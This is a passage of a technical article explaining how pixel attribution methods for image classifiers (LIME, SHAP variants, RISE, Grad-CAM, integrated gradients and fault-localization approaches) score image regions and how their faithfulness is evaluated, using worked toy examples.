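# Evaluating pixel attribution methods for image classifiers

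## What pixel attribution is and what makes it hard to check

Pixel attribution is a way to explain an image classifier's decision about a single image. An attribution method scores each pixel, or each small region, by how much it matters to that decision. Together the scores form an attribution map (many papers write "saliency map" or "importance map"), and sorting them from high to low gives a ranking. Developers use these maps to check whether a classifier has learned what they intended, and in medicine the maps are supposed to show which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. The many existing methods often produce different maps for the same image and classifier, so someone has to decide which map to believe.

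### From a photograph to a set of pixels

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the whole process with a photograph of a ladybug. Its tool, ReX, runs a neural network on many partly hidden copies of the photograph and calculates a score for each pixel. The scores can be drawn as a landscape, with height showing the score, or laid over the photograph as a heat map, with hotter colours for higher scores. Most users see attribution results as heat maps. ReX then adds pixels in order, highest score first, until the network classifies an image containing only those pixels as "ladybug". These pixels cover less than 1% of the photograph.

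A heat map gives every pixel a score but doesn't say how high a score must be for the pixel to count as important. If a method instead returns a set of pixels, it is clear which ones are included, and anyone with access to the classifier can test the set by running the classifier on it.

The classifier is a function that takes a grid of colour values, often 224 by 224 pixels, and returns one number for each possible label. In most classifiers, a last step called the softmax rescales these numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier's prediction is the label with the highest number, and that number is its confidence. The confidence need not be high. In Kelly and Chockler (2025), *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, the widely used network ResNet50 correctly labels a ladybug with a confidence of 0.46.

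Attribution methods differ in how much of this function they need access to. Query-only methods, also known as black-box methods, use only the classifier's outputs for the images they send it. Other methods use the gradient, which records how fast the confidence would change if each pixel changed slightly, or the values inside the network's layers. Grad-CAM, a popular example, follows the gradient back to the last convolutional layer and needs a single backward pass through the network. Query-only methods take more computation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), who introduced one such method in *RISE*, ran ResNet50 on 8,000 masked copies of each image. But a query-only method works on any classifier, including the proprietary ones common in healthcare, whose owners do not open them to inspection. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP, two of the best-known attribution methods, are query-only.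 So are methods based on statistical fault localization, which comes from software debugging, and causal responsibility, which comes from the theory of causation.

### Masking, and two ways for pixels to matter

An ordinary classifier needs a value for every pixel, so to find out what a pixel contributes, a query-only method has to replace it with something else. The replacement is called the masking value, or baseline, and can be black, the mean colour, a blur of the surroundings, or content from an image generator. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found on breast MRI scans that changing the masking value could change which attribution method ranked first. A copy of the image with some parts masked is called a mutant, a term from software testing. The method runs the classifier on each mutant, records the output and computes its scores from these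 records.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and since each can be either shown or masked, there are 2 to the power of 50,176 possible mutants. Methods avoid testing them all by sampling and by grouping pixels into regions, or superpixels, which they mask and score as units. Four regions allow only 16 combinations. Grouping makes the granularity coarser, where granularity is the size of the smallest region a method can score separately. On a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each cell of such an image holds 1,024 pixels, and if the edge of the ladybug runs through a cell, the insect and the leaf beside it get the same score.

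Mutants also give a precise meaning to the idea that some pixels "matter". A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still outputs the original label when all other pixels are masked. It is necessary if masking only that set changes the label. Kelly and Chockler found a set of ladybug pixels that is both sufficient and necessary. ResNet50 outputs "ladybug" when only those pixels are visible and "leaf beetle" when only those pixels are masked.

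Pixels that are sufficient for a label are often not necessary for it. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a starfish with four separate patches, each sufficient for the label "starfish". If one patch is masked, the classifier can still produce the label from any of the other three, so none of the four is necessary. In the causal literature, an "explanation" is a minimal sufficient set, which means that removing any pixel from it loses the label. Finding such a set exactly is infeasible for images of normal size, so tools approximate it with the greedy procedure from the ladybug example. The result is always sufficient but may not be minimal, because a pixel that looked important early on can become redundant once others are added.

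The greedy procedure also gives the simplest measure of a ranking. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) defines explanation size as the number of pixels in the extracted set divided by the number in the image. An explanation size of 10% on a 224 by 224 image means about 5,000 pixels. If a ranking puts useless pixels near the top, the procedure has to include more of the image before the label returns. Because the procedure works on any ranking, explanation size can be used to compare methods that weren't designed to output a pixel set.

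### Faithful and plausible maps

People tend to judge a heat map by whether it falls on the object. They are judging its plausibility, which is how well it matches what people think should matter. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the classifier actually uses. This distinction became standard through work on natural language processing, especially Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They argue that confusing the two is dangerous, and that the worst case may be an explanation that convinces people but misdescribes the model.

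Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on. A map that highlights the grass would then be faithful but implausible. A map that highlights the cow would look plausible to nearly everyone, but it would hide that the classifier will fail on a cow at the beach. Sun and colleagues found something similar in Xception, another image network. It had correctly labelled a picture "cowboy hat", but the pixels they extracted lay on the wearer's face. They interpreted this as a flaw in the network's reasoning, but if the map isn't faithful, the flaw is in the map instead.

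We therefore can't determine whether a map is faithful by comparing it with outlines drawn by people. Kelly and Chockler also point out that nothing in training requires a classifier to use cues that people understand.

### Insertion and deletion scores

The most common attempt to measure faithfulness without asking people uses two scores introduced by Petsiuk and colleagues, insertion and deletion. Both track the classifier's confidence in the original label as pixels are added or removed in ranked order.

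Cut the ranking into n equal steps. For insertion, start from a fully masked image and restore the next batch of pixels at each step, highest-ranked first. For deletion, start from the original image and mask the next batch at each step, again highest-ranked first. Write hᵢ for the confidence after i steps, so that h₀ is the confidence at the start. Each score is the area under the curve of hᵢ plotted against i/n. With straight lines between the points, that area is

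score = (1/n) × (h₀/2 + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ₋₁ + hₙ/2)

With a good ranking, the confidence should rise quickly as pixels are inserted and fall quickly as they are deleted, giving a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred copy of the image and replace deleted pixels with a constant value.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cow" with confidence 0.80, and an attribution method has ranked the pixels. Five steps of 20% each might give these invented numbers.

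| Share of pixels restored or masked | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "cow", insertion | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Confidence in "cow", deletion | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For insertion, the four inner points sum to 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.85 + 0.90 = 2.85. The two end points, each halved, add 0.025 + 0.40 = 0.425. Dividing the total, 3.275, by five gives an insertion score of 0.655. The same calculation for the deletion row gives 0.245.

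Conventions for computing this score vary. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) averages the values after each step and leaves out the starting point, which here would give 0.73 instead of 0.655. The gap almost disappears when the curve has thousands of steps, but it is a reason to check how each paper's scores were computed before comparing them.

Explanation size depends on much less of the curve than the insertion score does. If "horse" still leads "cow" when 20% of the pixels are visible, and "cow" leads at 40%, then the explanation size, measured in steps of 20 percentage points, is 40%, whatever happens afterwards. The insertion score also depends on how confident the classifier becomes and how soon.

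In the example, the confidence peaks at 0.90 and then falls to 0.80 as the last fifth of the pixels is added. This also happens with real classifiers when the lowest-ranked pixels are evidence for another label. Some papers divide the score by the classifier's confidence in the original image, as Chockler and colleagues do to put confident and unconfident decisions on one scale. The cow's insertion score then becomes 0.655/0.80, or about 0.82. On other images the result can exceed 1, because the confidence can be higher with some pixels missing than on the full image. For a photograph of a peacock, the *Evaluation* page of ReX's documentation reports a sufficient set covering 1.67% of the image, an insertion score of 1.07 and a deletion score of 0.68.

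The peacock map has an excellent insertion score but a poor deletion score. The starfish photograph shows a milder version of the same disagreement, with 0.97 for insertion and 0.32 for deletion. Chockler and colleagues attribute this to the four sufficient patches, since the classifier's confidence cannot collapse until the masking has reached all of them. Neither score can simply be treated as the map's faithfulness, because a high insertion score requires only that the map rank a sufficient set of pixels early, while a low deletion score requires that it rank early the pixels the classifier cannot do without.

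### Why there is no answer key

All these measurements are proxies for the true importance of each pixel to a given network, which no one knows. A person can confirm that a photograph shows a ladybug by looking at it, but has no correct scores for its 50,176 pixels against which to check an attribution. Sun and colleagues call this lack of ground truth the biggest challenge in evaluating explanations. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, likewise say it is hard to tell which method works best because there are no "perfect" scores for comparison. In 2026, Møller and colleagues still describe how to verify attribution maps as an open question.

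Pixel attribution is hard to check, even though the classifier can be queried on any input, because the effect of a pixel depends on which other pixels are visible. Suppose a photograph shows two cows, either of which would be enough to produce the label. Masking the left cow changes nothing, so by that test its importance is zero, yet showing only the left cow still produces the label, so by that test it is sufficient. Both results are correct, and an importance score has to combine a huge number of such results into one figure. Different methods combine them differently, and Chockler and colleagues remark that the established methods differ even on what counts as an explanation. Ranking accuracy, meaning how closely the order of the pixels matches their real effect on the classifier, therefore has a definite value only once somebody has chosen a definition of "effect", and even then it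 usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly.

Human annotation cannot settle whether an attribution map is faithful to the classifier. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly attribution maps concentrate inside the outline of a brain tumour, on a scale where 1 is chance level. Their method had a median of 4.20 on meningiomas and only 1.73 on gliomas, although the two kinds of tumour take up similar shares of the image. They suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by swelling and displaced tissue outside the outline, in which case the low figure would penalise a faithful map. That is reasonable, since gliomas have blurred edges and meningiomas have sharp ones. But a map that was less faithful on gliomas would produce the same low figure, so comparing maps with outlines cannot show which explanation is right.

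Four kinds of evidence address the question indirectly. Proofs establish what a pixel ranking guarantees under stated assumptions about the classifier. Pixel-removal tests, such as insertion and deletion, run the classifier itself, but on images unlike those it was trained on. Some researchers plant the decisive pixels themselves so that they know the right answer. Studies with people and medical images compare maps with human judgement. This comparison tests plausibility directly, but it is evidence about faithfulness only where the classifier and the expert rely on the same thing.

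## How LIME, SHAP and related methods score image regions

LIME, SHAP and RISE can all work from a list of mutants and the classifier's output on each. They differ in how they turn that list into one score per region. Nobody knows what the scores should be for a real network, but if a classifier follows a simple enough rule, anyone can calculate the scores by hand and compare them with the rule.

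### Two toy classifiers

Divide a photograph of a cow into four regions: A (the head), B (the body), C (the legs) and D (the sky). Let the output be 1 if the classifier keeps the label "cow" and 0 if it loses it. One toy classifier, the OR classifier, keeps the label when A is visible or when both B and C are. The other, the AND classifier, keeps it when A is visible together with B or C. D never matters to either of them, so the outputs depend only on which of A, B and C are visible:

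| Visible | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR classifier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the OR classifier, the head is sufficient on its own but not necessary, because the body and legs together can replace it. For the AND classifier, the head is necessary, since no combination without it keeps the label, but it isn't sufficient on its own.

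### LIME, step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates the classifier near one image with a model simple enough to read. In its general form, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g approximates the classifier f on altered copies of the image, weighted by their closeness π to the original, and Ω penalises complexity. For images, g is nearly always linear. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the standard software's default behaviour.

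LIME first segments the image with the quickshift algorithm. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups the points around the areas where they are densest. In Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, this produced an average of about 60 regions per image. LIME doesn't change these regions afterwards, so the quality of the segmentation limits the quality of its map.

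LIME then makes 1,000 mutants of the image. In each one, every region has an independent 50% chance of being filled with its own mean colour, and is otherwise left unchanged. For each mutant i, the classifier returns its confidence yᵢ in the label.

Mutants that resemble the original count for more in what follows. If a share v of the regions is visible, the mutant's weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √v)² / (2ν²))

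where the width ν is 0.25 by default. The complete image would have weight 1, a mutant with half its regions visible has weight 0.50, and one with a quarter visible has weight 0.14.

Finally LIME fits the linear model. Write zᵢⱼ = 1 if region j is visible in mutant i and 0 if it is masked. With d regions, LIME looks for the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁ to β_d that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β₁zᵢ₁ − … − β_d zᵢ_d)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

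The first sum is the weighted squared error of the imitation. The second is a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. At the default λ = 1, the penalty has little effect when there are many more mutants than regions. The coefficient βⱼ is the score of region j, and every pixel in the region gets this score. Users usually see the five regions with the highest positive coefficients highlighted.

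The 2016 version instead greyed out the masked regions and selected a fixed number of regions (ten in the published photographs) before fitting their coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues also named two limits that still apply. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of visible and masked regions can explain the label. If the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

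Both toy classifiers are far from linear. If we fit a linear model to either classifier's outputs on all 16 mutants of the four regions, weighting the mutants equally and omitting the penalty, each region's coefficient is the classifier's mean output over the mutants that show the region minus its mean output over those that mask it.

For the OR classifier, the output is always 1 when A is visible. When A is masked, the output is 1 only if B and C are both visible, which happens in a quarter of the cases. A's coefficient is therefore 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. When B is visible, the output is 1 unless A and C are both masked, so its mean is 3/4. When B is masked, the output is 1 only if A is visible, so its mean is 1/2. B's coefficient is the difference, 1/4. C's is also 1/4 by symmetry, and D's is 0.

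For the AND classifier, A's two means are 3/4 and 0, and B's are 1/2 and 1/4. The coefficients of A, B, C and D are again 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 0.

### What Garreau and Mardaoui proved about the coefficients

Two LIME runs on the same image can give different scores because LIME randomly chooses which regions to hide in each perturbed image. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of perturbed images grows, provided the classifier's output is bounded and the fit has no ridge penalty. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a default run will come close to those values. The number of perturbed images it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of regions, and for 60 regions that factor alone is 2.8 trillion. This bound is probably very loose, since the coefficients came out close to the predicted values when they ran LIME on handwritten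 digits with 1,000 perturbed images and simple made-up classifiers.

They also derived a formula for the target. With equal weights it reduces to

βⱼ = 2 × (mean output when region j is visible − mean output over all mutants)

which is the rule applied above to the toy classifiers, written differently. The formula is linear in the classifier, so if a classifier's output is the sum of two others, LIME's explanation of it is the sum of their explanations.

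A shape detector outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one region, that region gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape spreads over p regions, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1) when the weights are close to equal, and the rest still get about 0. Garreau and Mardaoui find this reassuring, and it is for the ranking, since the relevant regions all get the highest coefficients. The size of the coefficients is harder to interpret. If the shape touches five regions, each gets about 1/16, although masking any one of them makes the detector fail. The coefficients shrink even when only a sliver of the shape crosses into a neighbouring region.

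For a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, a region's coefficient is calculated by multiplying each pixel's weight by the difference between its original and masking values, then summing the results. A region that already looks like its replacement therefore scores close to zero, even if the classifier depends heavily on it. By default, LIME replaces each region with its own mean colour, so any region of uniform colour gets a score close to zero.

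### Shapley values

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of dividing what a group of players earn together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed it as a common standard for attribution methods. For an image, the regions are the players, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the regions in the set S are visible. With d regions, the Shapley value of region i is

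φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The factorials look forbidding but have a simple meaning. Start with everything masked, reveal the regions one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes at the moment region i appears. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

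For the toy classifiers, D can be left out because revealing it never changes anything, which leaves six orders of A, B and C. With the OR classifier, revealing A produces the label unless B and C have both been revealed already, so A gets the credit in four of the six orders. The credit goes to C in the order B, C, A and to B in the order C, B, A. With the AND classifier, revealing A produces the label if B or C has already been revealed, which also happens in four orders. In the other two, A comes first and the credit goes to whichever of B and C comes second. For both classifiers, the Shapley values of A, B, C and D are therefore 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0.

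Lundberg and Lee's case for Shapley values rests on a uniqueness theorem. They consider methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, one from each feature, and show that only the Shapley value satisfies three axioms:

- Local accuracy: the scores, added to the output with everything masked, give the output on the original image.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets no score.
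- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

The toy scores satisfy local accuracy, since 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1. The equally weighted linear coefficients do not, because they add up to 5/4. Missingness places no constraint on image explanations, because every region is present in the original image. The theorem doesn't establish whether an explanation should satisfy the other two axioms. There are also formal objections to using Shapley values for this purpose at all.

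SHAP defines v(S) as the classifier's average output over everything the hidden regions might have contained, given what the visible ones show, but in practice it usually replaces the hidden regions with fixed masking values. Lundberg and Lee justify this by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. Neither assumption holds for neural networks that classify photographs, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) starts from the fact that pixels are not independent.

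### KernelSHAP, GradientShap and PartitionSHAP

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the classifier's output for every combination of masked and unmasked regions, and an image with 60 regions has more than a billion billion combinations. SHAP methods differ in how they avoid this exact calculation and in what they treat as a feature.

KernelSHAP borrows LIME's regression. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the regression has no penalty, includes every mutant, and gives a mutant that shows the set S the weight

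π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| regions out of d. For the completely masked and the completely visible image the weight is infinite, which forces the linear model to match the classifier on those two, and local accuracy follows. With four regions, a mutant showing one region or three has weight 1/4 and a mutant showing two has weight 1/8. KernelSHAP thus gives most weight to mutants that are nearly empty or nearly complete, whereas LIME favours only the nearly complete ones. In practice it uses a sample of mutants, and the result is an estimate.

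KernelSHAP's features are whatever groups of pixels the user supplies. If the user supplies none, the version in Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods, treats every number in the input as a separate feature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels then has 150,528 features. Captum's *kernel shap* page recommends grouping pixels into superpixels instead. Published results for "KernelSHAP" can therefore come from different procedures. Chockler and colleagues used Captum's tools at their default settings in their comparison, so their KernelSHAP probably scored individual colour values.

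GradientShap needs the gradient, so it is not query-only. As Captum describes it, the method adds some noise to the image, draws a baseline image at random from a supplied collection, and picks a random point on the straight line between the two. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between image and baseline, and averages over many such draws. Leaving out the noise, the score of feature i is the average of

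(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′)

where x is the image, x′ the random baseline and α a random number between 0 and 1. Gevaert and colleagues list the same formula as "expected gradients". Each colour value of each pixel is a feature with its own score. The average approximates a Shapley value under the same two assumptions, independence and linearity.

PartitionSHAP also needs only queries to the model, but it works with a hierarchy of regions. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes how it handles images. It cuts the image in half across its longer side, then cuts each half in half, and so on. To score one half, it averages what that half adds when the other half is visible and what it adds when the other half is masked. It repeats this procedure for the quarters inside each half. Game theorists call the result the Owen value. Cutting the whole image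 to a depth of k produces 2^k rectangles and takes on the order of 4^k queries, which is the square of the number of rectangles. This agrees with the SHAP library's documentation, which describes PartitionSHAP as quadratic and KernelSHAP as exponential. To save queries, PartitionSHAP always cuts the rectangle with the highest total score next, until it reaches its query limit. The features are therefore rectangles, which are smaller where the scores are high.

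Owen values save queries by skipping some combinations of regions, which can change the scores. Suppose the four toy regions form a square, with A and B on top and C and D below, and the first cut separates top from bottom. When PartitionSHAP scores C, the top half is either entirely visible or entirely masked. If it is visible, A and B are enough to produce the label without C, and if it is masked, adding C does not restore the label. C therefore gets 0, while A gets 3/4 and B gets 1/4, for both toy classifiers. If the first cut separates left from right, C gets 1/4 and B gets 0. B and C have identical roles in both classifiers, so ordinary Shapley values give them equal scores. The direction of the first cut is arbitrary for a square image because neither side is longer.

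Rashid and colleagues' method replaces the rectangles with a tree built by merging neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and *O-Shap* also proposes a new way to form the groups. Both try to make the hierarchy follow the objects in the image, which should keep pixels that jointly affect the classifier's output in the same group, but they still leave out some combinations.

### RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues score a pixel by the classifier's expected output given that the pixel is visible:

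S(pixel) = E[ f(masked image) | pixel visible ]

RISE estimates each pixel's importance from random masks. It multiplies each mask by the classifier's confidence on the masked image, adds up the results, and divides by how often each pixel is visible on average. It needs no segmentation. To make a mask, it randomly switches the cells of a small grid on or off, smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and shifts it by a random number of pixels. Neighbouring pixels can therefore receive different scores, although no mask isolates a single pixel. The smooth enlargement also leaves some pixels dimmed instead of fully shown or masked. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that if one ignores this dimming, a pixel's score is the mean prediction over the masks that include it.

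The table of outputs gives the means for the four toy regions when a fair coin is flipped for each. For the OR classifier, A scores 1, B and C each score 3/4, and D scores 5/8. For the AND classifier, A scores 3/4, B and C each score 1/2, and D scores 3/8.

D scores well above zero even though it has no effect on either classifier. For the OR classifier, the label survives in 5/8 of all mutants, so it also survives in 5/8 of the mutants that show D. When each region is shown or hidden by an independent fair coin flip, its RISE score is the overall mean plus half its coefficient in an equally weighted linear fit. RISE therefore ranks the regions within one image in the same order as those coefficients, but a region's score means little by itself. For example, the sky scores higher in the OR classifier (5/8) than the body does in the AND classifier (1/2), even though only the body has an effect.

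If the formulas rank regions so similarly, most of the differences between published maps should come from elsewhere. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested this by giving several methods the same regions and the same random mutants. They scored the maps with a variant of the insertion score minus the deletion score. With 4,000 or 8,000 mutants per image, LIME's formula reached 25.8%, RISE's 25.6% and KernelSHAP's 24.0%. With only 50 mutants, RISE's formula reached 16.0%, while the other two fell to 6.8%. This is probably because LIME and KernelSHAP fit a regression, which with up to 49 regions and an intercept can have about as many unknowns as observations, whereas RISE takes a mean, which loses accuracy more gradually.

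### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It uses the formula given for GradientShap with a single fixed baseline, usually a black image. The method fades the baseline into the photograph in 20 to 300 steps, averages each pixel's gradient over those steps, and multiplies the average by the pixel's change in value. Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the photograph and the baseline, but they can divide that total differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole score to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path, while Shapley values split it equally. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the photograph scores zero. Garreau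 and Mardaoui found that summing integrated gradients over LIME's regions approximates LIME's coefficients when the classifier is smooth. On three large networks, the overlap between the two methods' top five regions, measured as the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in either, averaged 0.35 to 0.43, compared with about 0.05 for regions chosen at random.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the values inside the network instead of masks. The last convolutional layer holds many feature maps, small grids that each record where a learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to the map's cells, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, so that only evidence for the label remains. For the VGG network, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which Grad-CAM stretches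 over the image. Each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels in an image of 224 by 224.

| Method | What gets a score of its own | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A superpixel fixed in advance | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Any group the user supplies | Outputs |
| PartitionSHAP | A rectangle of varying size | Outputs |
| GradientShap | A colour value of one pixel | Gradient |
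| RISE | A pixel, smoothed over about one grid cell | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | A colour value of one pixel | Gradient |
| Grad-CAM | A cell of the last convolutional layer | Gradient and layer values |

### Sufficient and necessary regions can get the same score

The toy classifiers put the query-only scores side by side:

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, both classifiers | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
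| Equally weighted linear coefficient, both classifiers | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| RISE, OR classifier | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| RISE, AND classifier | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

All three methods rank the regions sensibly, with A first and D last. But neither Shapley values nor equally weighted LIME distinguishes the OR classifier, for which the head alone is enough, from the AND classifier, for which the head is always needed.

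The AND classifier keeps the label with a given set of regions visible exactly when the OR classifier loses it with only the remaining regions visible. So if a region makes a difference to one classifier in some mutant, it makes the same difference to the other in the mutant where every other region is switched between visible and masked. Shapley values and equal weights give these two mutants the same weight, so the two classifiers' scores have to agree.

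LIME's default weights give more weight to mutants with most regions visible. With four regions and the default width, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula gives A a coefficient of about 0.56 for the OR classifier and 0.93 for the AND classifier. This gap nearly disappears at realistic numbers of regions. Suppose the image has 60 regions, and the extra 56 matter as little as the sky. Nearly every mutant then shows about half of the regions, so its weight hardly depends on which of A, B and C are visible, and the two coefficients are roughly 0.74 and 0.76.

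Every RISE score for the AND classifier is 1/4 lower than the matching score for the OR classifier. A heat map that scales its colours from the lowest score to the highest removes this difference, so the two pictures are identical.

The classifier's outputs contain the missing information before any method averages them. For example, on the mutant that shows only the head, the OR classifier outputs 1 and the AND classifier outputs 0.

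## How statistical fault localization ranks pixels

Statistical fault localization (SFL) is a debugging technique that looks for the faulty line of a program by counting how often each line runs when tests fail. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019) applied it to image classifiers, with pixels in place of program lines and mutants in place of tests. They first named their tool Protozoa, then renamed it DeepCover in the version that Sun and colleagues published in 2020. Like LIME, SHAP and RISE, DeepCover reduces the outputs on many mutants to one score per pixel. It then ranks the pixels by score and runs the classifier again to build a sufficient pixel set from the ranking.

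### Counting passing and failing tests

A developer runs a program on a set of tests and records, for each test, whether it passed and which statements it executed. Every statement then has four counts:

| | Failing tests | Passing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Executed the statement | EF | EP |
| Did not execute it | NF | NP |

A statement looks suspicious if failing tests execute it often and passing tests seldom do. The debugging literature contains more than a hundred formulas for turning the counts into a suspiciousness score, and DeepCover offers four of them:

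- Ochiai: EF / √((EF + NF) × (EF + EP))
- Tarantula: [EF / (EF + NF)] / [EF / (EF + NF) + EP / (EP + NP)]
- Zoltar: EF / (EF + NF + EP + 10,000 × NF × EP / EF)
- Wong-II: EF − EP

This form of Zoltar comes from *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020), which used SFL to find the decisions that matter most to a trained game-playing agent. The 2019 paper has EF instead of NF in the last term, which is probably a misprint because EF would cancel there.

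Sun (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, gives a small example with four tests, two of which fail. The formulas give these scores for the program's four statements:

| Statement | EF | EP | NF | NP | Ochiai | Tarantula | Zoltar | Wong-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0 |
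| C2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A developer would inspect C4 first, since both failing tests execute it and no passing test does. Tarantula gives C3 and C4 the same score, because it gives the top score to any statement that only failing tests execute, even if just one of them does. Zoltar gives C5 a score near zero, because a passing test executes it and a failing test skips it. That is sensible if the program has a single bug, since every failing test must then have executed the bug. No formula is best for all programs, and Pouget and colleagues recommend using several.

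### Pixels as statements

A pixel counts as "executed" in a mutant that shows it and "not executed" in a mutant that masks it. In the 2019 paper, DeepCover counts a mutant as passing if the classifier still gives it the original label and as failing if the label changes. EF is the number of failing mutants that show the pixel.

Taken literally, this definition ranks pixels backwards. The OR classifier from the cow photograph keeps the label when the head (A) is visible, or when the body (B) and legs (C) both are. Of the 16 mutants made by masking the four regions, ten keep the label and six lose it. No mutant that shows the head loses the label, so A's EF and Ochiai score are both 0. Two of the eight mutants that show the body lose the label, so B scores 2/√(6 × 8), or 0.29, and so does C. The sky (D) has no effect on the classifier, but three of the eight mutants that show it lose the label,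 so it scores 3/√(6 × 8), or 0.43, and ranks first. The other three formulas also rank the sky first and the head last.

The mistake comes from carrying over the word "failing". A debugger wants to know what causes a failure, so it looks for statements that occur together with failures. An explanation of the label "cow" should look for regions that occur together with that label, so the mutants that keep the label should take the place of the failing tests. EF then counts the mutants that show the region and keep the label. The head gets 8/√(10 × 8), and all four formulas rank the regions sensibly:

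| Score for the OR classifier | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai, as defined in the paper | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Ochiai, roles swapped | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Tarantula, roles swapped | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Zoltar, roles swapped | 0.80 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| Wong-II, roles swapped | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Sun repeats the backwards definition in the 2022 slides, and Pouget and colleagues use the equivalent for agents, where EF counts the failed runs in which the agent followed its own policy in a given state. Their results suggest that the software does something else. The agents performed about as well as before, or only slightly worse, when they followed their own policy only in the top-ranked states and took a simple default action everywhere else, often in 90% of states. This would be very unlikely if the ranking put the least useful decisions first.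 DeepCover's small explanations would also be hard to explain if its ranking started with irrelevant pixels. The programs therefore probably swap the roles, or sort the scores from low to high, which gives the same order on the toy classifier. An implementation based on the text needs one of these two changes.

### Keeping the mutants balanced

With only four regions it is possible to try every mask, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels requires a sample. If nearly all the mutants in the sample keep the label, or nearly all lose it, the counts contain little information about which pixels made the difference. DeepCover therefore adjusts the amount of masking as it goes:

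1. Choose a fifth of the pixels at random and set them to a background colour.
2. Run the classifier on this mutant and record whether it keeps the label.
3. If it does, mask a larger share of the pixels in the next mutant, by one sixth of the image. If it does not, mask a smaller share, by the same amount.
4. Repeat until there are 2,000 mutants.

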